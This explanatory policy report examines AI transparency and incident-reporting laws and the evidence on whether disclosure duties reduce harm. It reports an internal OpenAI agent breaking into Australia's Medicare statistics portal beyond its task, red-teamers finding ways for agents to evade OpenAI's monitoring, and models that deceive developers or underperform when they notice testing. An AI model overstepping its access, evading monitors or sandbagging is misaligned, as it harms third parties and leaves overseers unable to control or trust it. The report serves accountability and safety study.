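A case may depend on whether the Act covers testing. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could respond by citing Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use (RGPD, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). If the lawyers are right, a company might not have to report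 that an unreleased model had hacked a hospital, although it would have to report the same attack by a model on sale.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Californians can therefore expect to read documents that EU residents may see only in summary, although companies may redact trade secrets and security details.

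SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports stay confidential. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law more closely. It applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

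Federal commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord does not legally require them to publish what the auditors find. Three major proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would create a federal regulator for the most capable models, but none was law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

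### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows the value of disclosure and the limits of these laws. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

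Documents released in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency running Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
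| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. Services Australia needed to know how the agent had got in so that it could fix the weakness before somebody else used it. OpenAI's email described the weakness, and the agency was working on a repair within days of reading it. The agency didn't need to know why the agent had broken in, but OpenAI would need to find out to prevent another attack.

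Reporting deadlines would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. A deadline that starts when the company finds out wouldn't have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send the email. The EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have cut that by 24 days, but the report would have gone to European authorities, and the code doesn't require companies to warn an Australian agency.

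SB 53 probably would not have helped either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Discussing other incidents with OpenAI's agents, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI was then developing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, but Johnston would prefer to expand the laws.

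A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, mostly about trivial events, and a small office could miss the important ones. Even so, it seems reasonable to require a developer whose model has broken into an organisation's computers to tell that organisation promptly. The victim could clearly use the information, and the developer would have only one recipient to find.

### Evaluators inside the companies

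All these reports depend on developers describing themselves honestly. The EU code tries to reduce this dependence by asking companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes access to versions with the fewest safeguards and, if available, the models' written reasoning. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

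Anthropic and OpenAI have recently gone further. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

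In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Access like this can reveal things a company might not think to put in a report. Before those agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

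The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is. A bank examiner has legal powers and can come back next year whether or not the bank likes the findings, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Outsiders also have trouble judging redactions, since a single deleted number could be a trade secret or the most worrying result in the report. It would help if evaluators could always say how much a company had removed and whether they thought the removal was justified.

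### Why developers don't have to explain outputs

The EU code's rules on serious incidents come closest to a duty to explain. A company must provide a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the harm and "the factors that contributed to their generation", such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. For the Medicare breach, this might cover the agent's task, the commands it ran and the safeguards it lacked. The analysis would not have to trace the decision to break in through the neural network's calculations. The company can leave the analysis out of its first report and submit the final one up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

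The case for asking no more than this is strong. No existing method can reliably give a faithful explanation of a large language model's output, so a general duty to explain would mostly produce plausible text that nobody could check, whereas a regulator can at least repeat a safety test. Regulators also mainly want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital, and they can test that without knowing how the model does it. A duty to explain might even backfire if companies trained models to write reasoning that looked acceptable, since Google's training accident suggests that such training can hide bad behaviour.

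Testing also has limits. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, and its developer tests it 1,000 times. The developer has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model runs a million times a day after release, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. More tests would help find rare faults, but they would help less if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. The EU code's definition of deception includes models that notice they are under evaluation and deliberately underperform. People who understood the model's inner workings might be able to detect this before it misbehaves.

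The other objection is that the rules divide the burden unfairly between companies. Under the GDPR, a bank that lets a language model decide loans automatically must explain its refusals. The developer knows the model far better, but neither Article 53 nor the documentation form requires it to help with those explanations. The bank can choose a different model, but it may not find a developer that offers more help.

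The lawmakers seem right not to require explanations that nobody can yet produce reliably. They could still require developers to disclose how far people can understand their models, and the EU code already does a little of this. It suggests that developers use the Model Report to tell the AI Office if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. Lenders that rent the model need the same warning, and adding one line to the documentation form would give it to the companies that build the lenders' software.

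## Have disclosure duties reduced harm?

A disclosure duty reduces harm only if firms publish the information, somebody uses it, and the firms then change what they do. Suppose a law tells 100 employers with biased hiring tools to publish their test results. If 50 publish, outsiders read ten of the reports closely enough to object, and half of those objections lead to a repair, the law has fixed five tools. A study that counted only published reports would make the law look ten times as effective.

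The main studies of disclosure duties for AI measure compliance or use, but none measures whether harm fell. Better evidence about harm comes from studies of older disclosure duties, such as those covering credit reports, pay and restaurant hygiene.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion.

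DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties for employers. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they will use the tool and what it assesses. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that employers need not offer candidates a human alternative unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

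The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators use a threshold of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figure might help someone sue under federal discrimination law.

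### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* measures both compliance and how easily job seekers could use the disclosures. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for disclosures from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 5% had posted an audit. The number of published audits later rose to at least 116 by early November 2024.

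These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor or overrules people's conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, but not if the score gets 40% and the interview 60%. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

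The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in *Auditing Work*, auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

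Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of the tools fall below 0.8. If 30% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 5% of those with bad results do, the public sees 18 good reports and two bad ones. That makes 90% of the published results good, compared with 60% of all results. An employer might well prefer not to publish, since the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more.

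Job seekers would have struggled to use even the reports that existed. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they identified as audits were audits. None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers also left out a fifth of the impact ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people.

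*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. To find out, they would first need to know which employers use the tools.

### The Comptroller checks the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. An IT supplier's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, counts only two real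 complaints in two years.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing, among whom violations may be more common.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance because the department waits for complaints, and a rejected applicant who never received a notice has little reason to complain. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

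WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. If that extends to hiring tools, repeating the Cornell search would show whether the low numbers came from weak enforcement or from the law itself. More inspectors could force covered employers to publish, but the law would still not apply to an employer that gives the interview more weight than the score.

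### Scoring the companies that build the models

For general-purpose models, the best record of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. It measures what companies make public, whether or not a law requires it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 questions each, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

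| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

Some of the fall in scores since 2024 comes from harder questions. The researchers wrote 55 new ones for 2025 and left only nine unchanged. A company could once earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, but now it has to name the abilities it deliberately trained. Some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

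The scores are weak evidence of whether legal duties work. The companies wrote their reports before the EU's duties on them began in August 2025, and Wan and colleagues believe the EU's code of practice had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Companies that signed at least part of the code scored an average of 11.2 points more than the others, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap shrinks to about four points.

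A later edition would be a better test, but only of the disclosures the EU requires, chiefly the summary of training content. Companies earned just 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, so that score should rise noticeably if the duty works. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a way to judge the quality of the summaries, which matters because a company could publish one that helps nobody.

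Supervisors worried about monoculture would learn little from what companies publish now. No company gives detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, and companies earned only 29% of the points for questions such as which products, businesses and governments rely on it.

### Requests, registers and credit reports

Some researchers have tested disclosure rights by using them. Jacob Dexe and colleagues (2022) had customers ask 26 insurers in five European countries how they set premiums, and found gaps in the replies. René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten (2018) studied more than a hundred requests for personal data that volunteers sent under the rules that preceded the GDPR. Many organisations did not comply properly, and the volunteers rarely felt that the replies showed them what happened to their data. They learned more by comparing the replies they received to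 similar requests. Both studies measure compliance, and the second also measures use. Replies may have improved since the EU's top court specified in 2025 what an explanation must contain.

Public registers of algorithms depend on officials to fill them in. New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city's March list contained a record number of tools, which could mean either that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting it more fully. The number of entries measures compliance at best. Entries can also lack detail, as Amsterdam's did for its welfare model.

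Credit reports provide clearer evidence that disclosure can help individuals. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people check their reports from the three main credit agencies and dispute any mistakes. One in five got an error corrected, and about one in 20 saw a credit score change by more than 25 points. These score changes come close to a measure of harm, because a wrong score can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. But the participants had expert help, so people acting alone would probably correct fewer errors. Participants could also check the facts on file against their own records, without needing an explanation of how the score worked.

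In an experiment by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman (2021) with more than 400,000 American student loan borrowers, the lender emailed a randomly chosen group to say that they could view their credit scores. That group later had fewer overdue accounts and slightly higher scores than the borrowers who got no such emails. Scores rose because borrowers changed their behaviour, so the result doesn't suggest that disclosure would correct a scoring model that treats some of them unfairly.

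### Places with and without a duty

Comparing similar places is the most direct way to find out whether a duty reduces harm, but it can mislead. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Their estimate was for years a leading example of successful disclosure. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) later showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grading began, and that illness afterwards fell in neighbouring counties too, including those that had not changed their rules.

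A Danish law has worked better. Since 2006 it has required larger firms to give employees pay statistics broken down by sex. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2022) compared these firms with slightly smaller, exempt ones and found that the law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points. It did so mainly by slowing men's pay rises, which not everyone would count as a reduction in harm. The law had advantages over Local Law 144. Coverage depended on a firm's number of employees, which the firm cannot easily dispute, and the figures went to employees, who could complain to their managers.

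Researchers could compare hiring in New York with hiring in another city before and after July 2023, but low compliance would make any effect hard to see. Suppose every employer that published an audit reduced the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants by three percentage points. If only 5% of employers published one, the citywide gap would shrink by 0.15 points. Even with 83,000 fictitious applications, as in the American experiment on large firms, researchers could measure the gap only to within about half a point.

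### When disclosure backfires

People can game criteria once they know them. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found a case in Colombia, where a poverty score decided who could get welfare benefits. After the government gave local officials the formula, a suspicious number of households began scoring just poor enough to qualify.

This is a good argument against giving an exact formula to people who also control the inputs, but a weaker one against disclosure in general. In Colombia, officials had the formula and influence over the data, and there was less manipulation where there were more community organisations. Gaming can also be harmless. A borrower who pays on time to raise a credit score becomes a safer borrower. Adding a fashionable word to a CV because a hiring tool rewards it doesn't make someone a better candidate, but the tool was already choosing people for a bad reason.

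Documentation might also make people trust a system too much. In experiments by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. *Null Compliance* cites research in which employers' diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal information that exposed them to discrimination. A notice that an independent auditor has tested a hiring tool could similarly reassure applicants, even if the tool did badly.

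*Null Compliance* also cites a study that found the opposite effect, in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. None of this research tested documents about AI, so it is stronger evidence that wording matters than of which way people will react. A regulator could test a notice on a few hundred job seekers before requiring it, and could insist that the notice put the worst result first.

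Firms can escape a duty by arguing that it doesn't cover them. New York City made this easier by narrowing its law's scope late in the drafting, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. One employer in the Cornell study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool fell outside the law. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere.

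It is hard to say whether that last employer's applicants are better off. They avoid a possibly biased tool, but face human recruiters whose bias nobody has to audit. For the other employers, one remedy is a broader definition, such as the "materially influences" test in Colorado's new law, though employers could still dispute whether it covers them. A cheaper addition would be to require any employer that uses a hiring tool but considers itself exempt to say so publicly and explain why. An employer with neither an audit nor a statement would then be either using no tool or breaking the law, and an inspector could find out which.

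### Publishing results or testing properly

Local Law 144 combines disclosure with outside testing, so some of its failures come from the auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can examine the supplier's software and training data.

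A hiring tool can also pass its audit and still discriminate. A Stanford study found this happening by race and role (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). An acceptable overall ratio can hide disparities in individual positions, as it did at the hiring company pymetrics.

More thorough tests find more faults, as the Comptroller's staff showed in New York and the METR and Redwood researchers showed at OpenAI. These cases suggest that testers' access and skill matter more than whether a report exists. They don't show that testing reduces harm, because finding a fault helps only if someone then fixes it.

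The best evidence that audits can reduce harm comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The reports went to a regulator that could punish violations, so the improvement did not depend on the public reading them.

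In New York's hiring audits, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, a weakness that the experiment with Indian plants removed. The city could charge employers a fee, assign auditors at random and repeat a sample of their tests. It would also need an enforceable standard, such as a minimum ratio, because its employers face no legal limit like the one the Indian plants had to meet.
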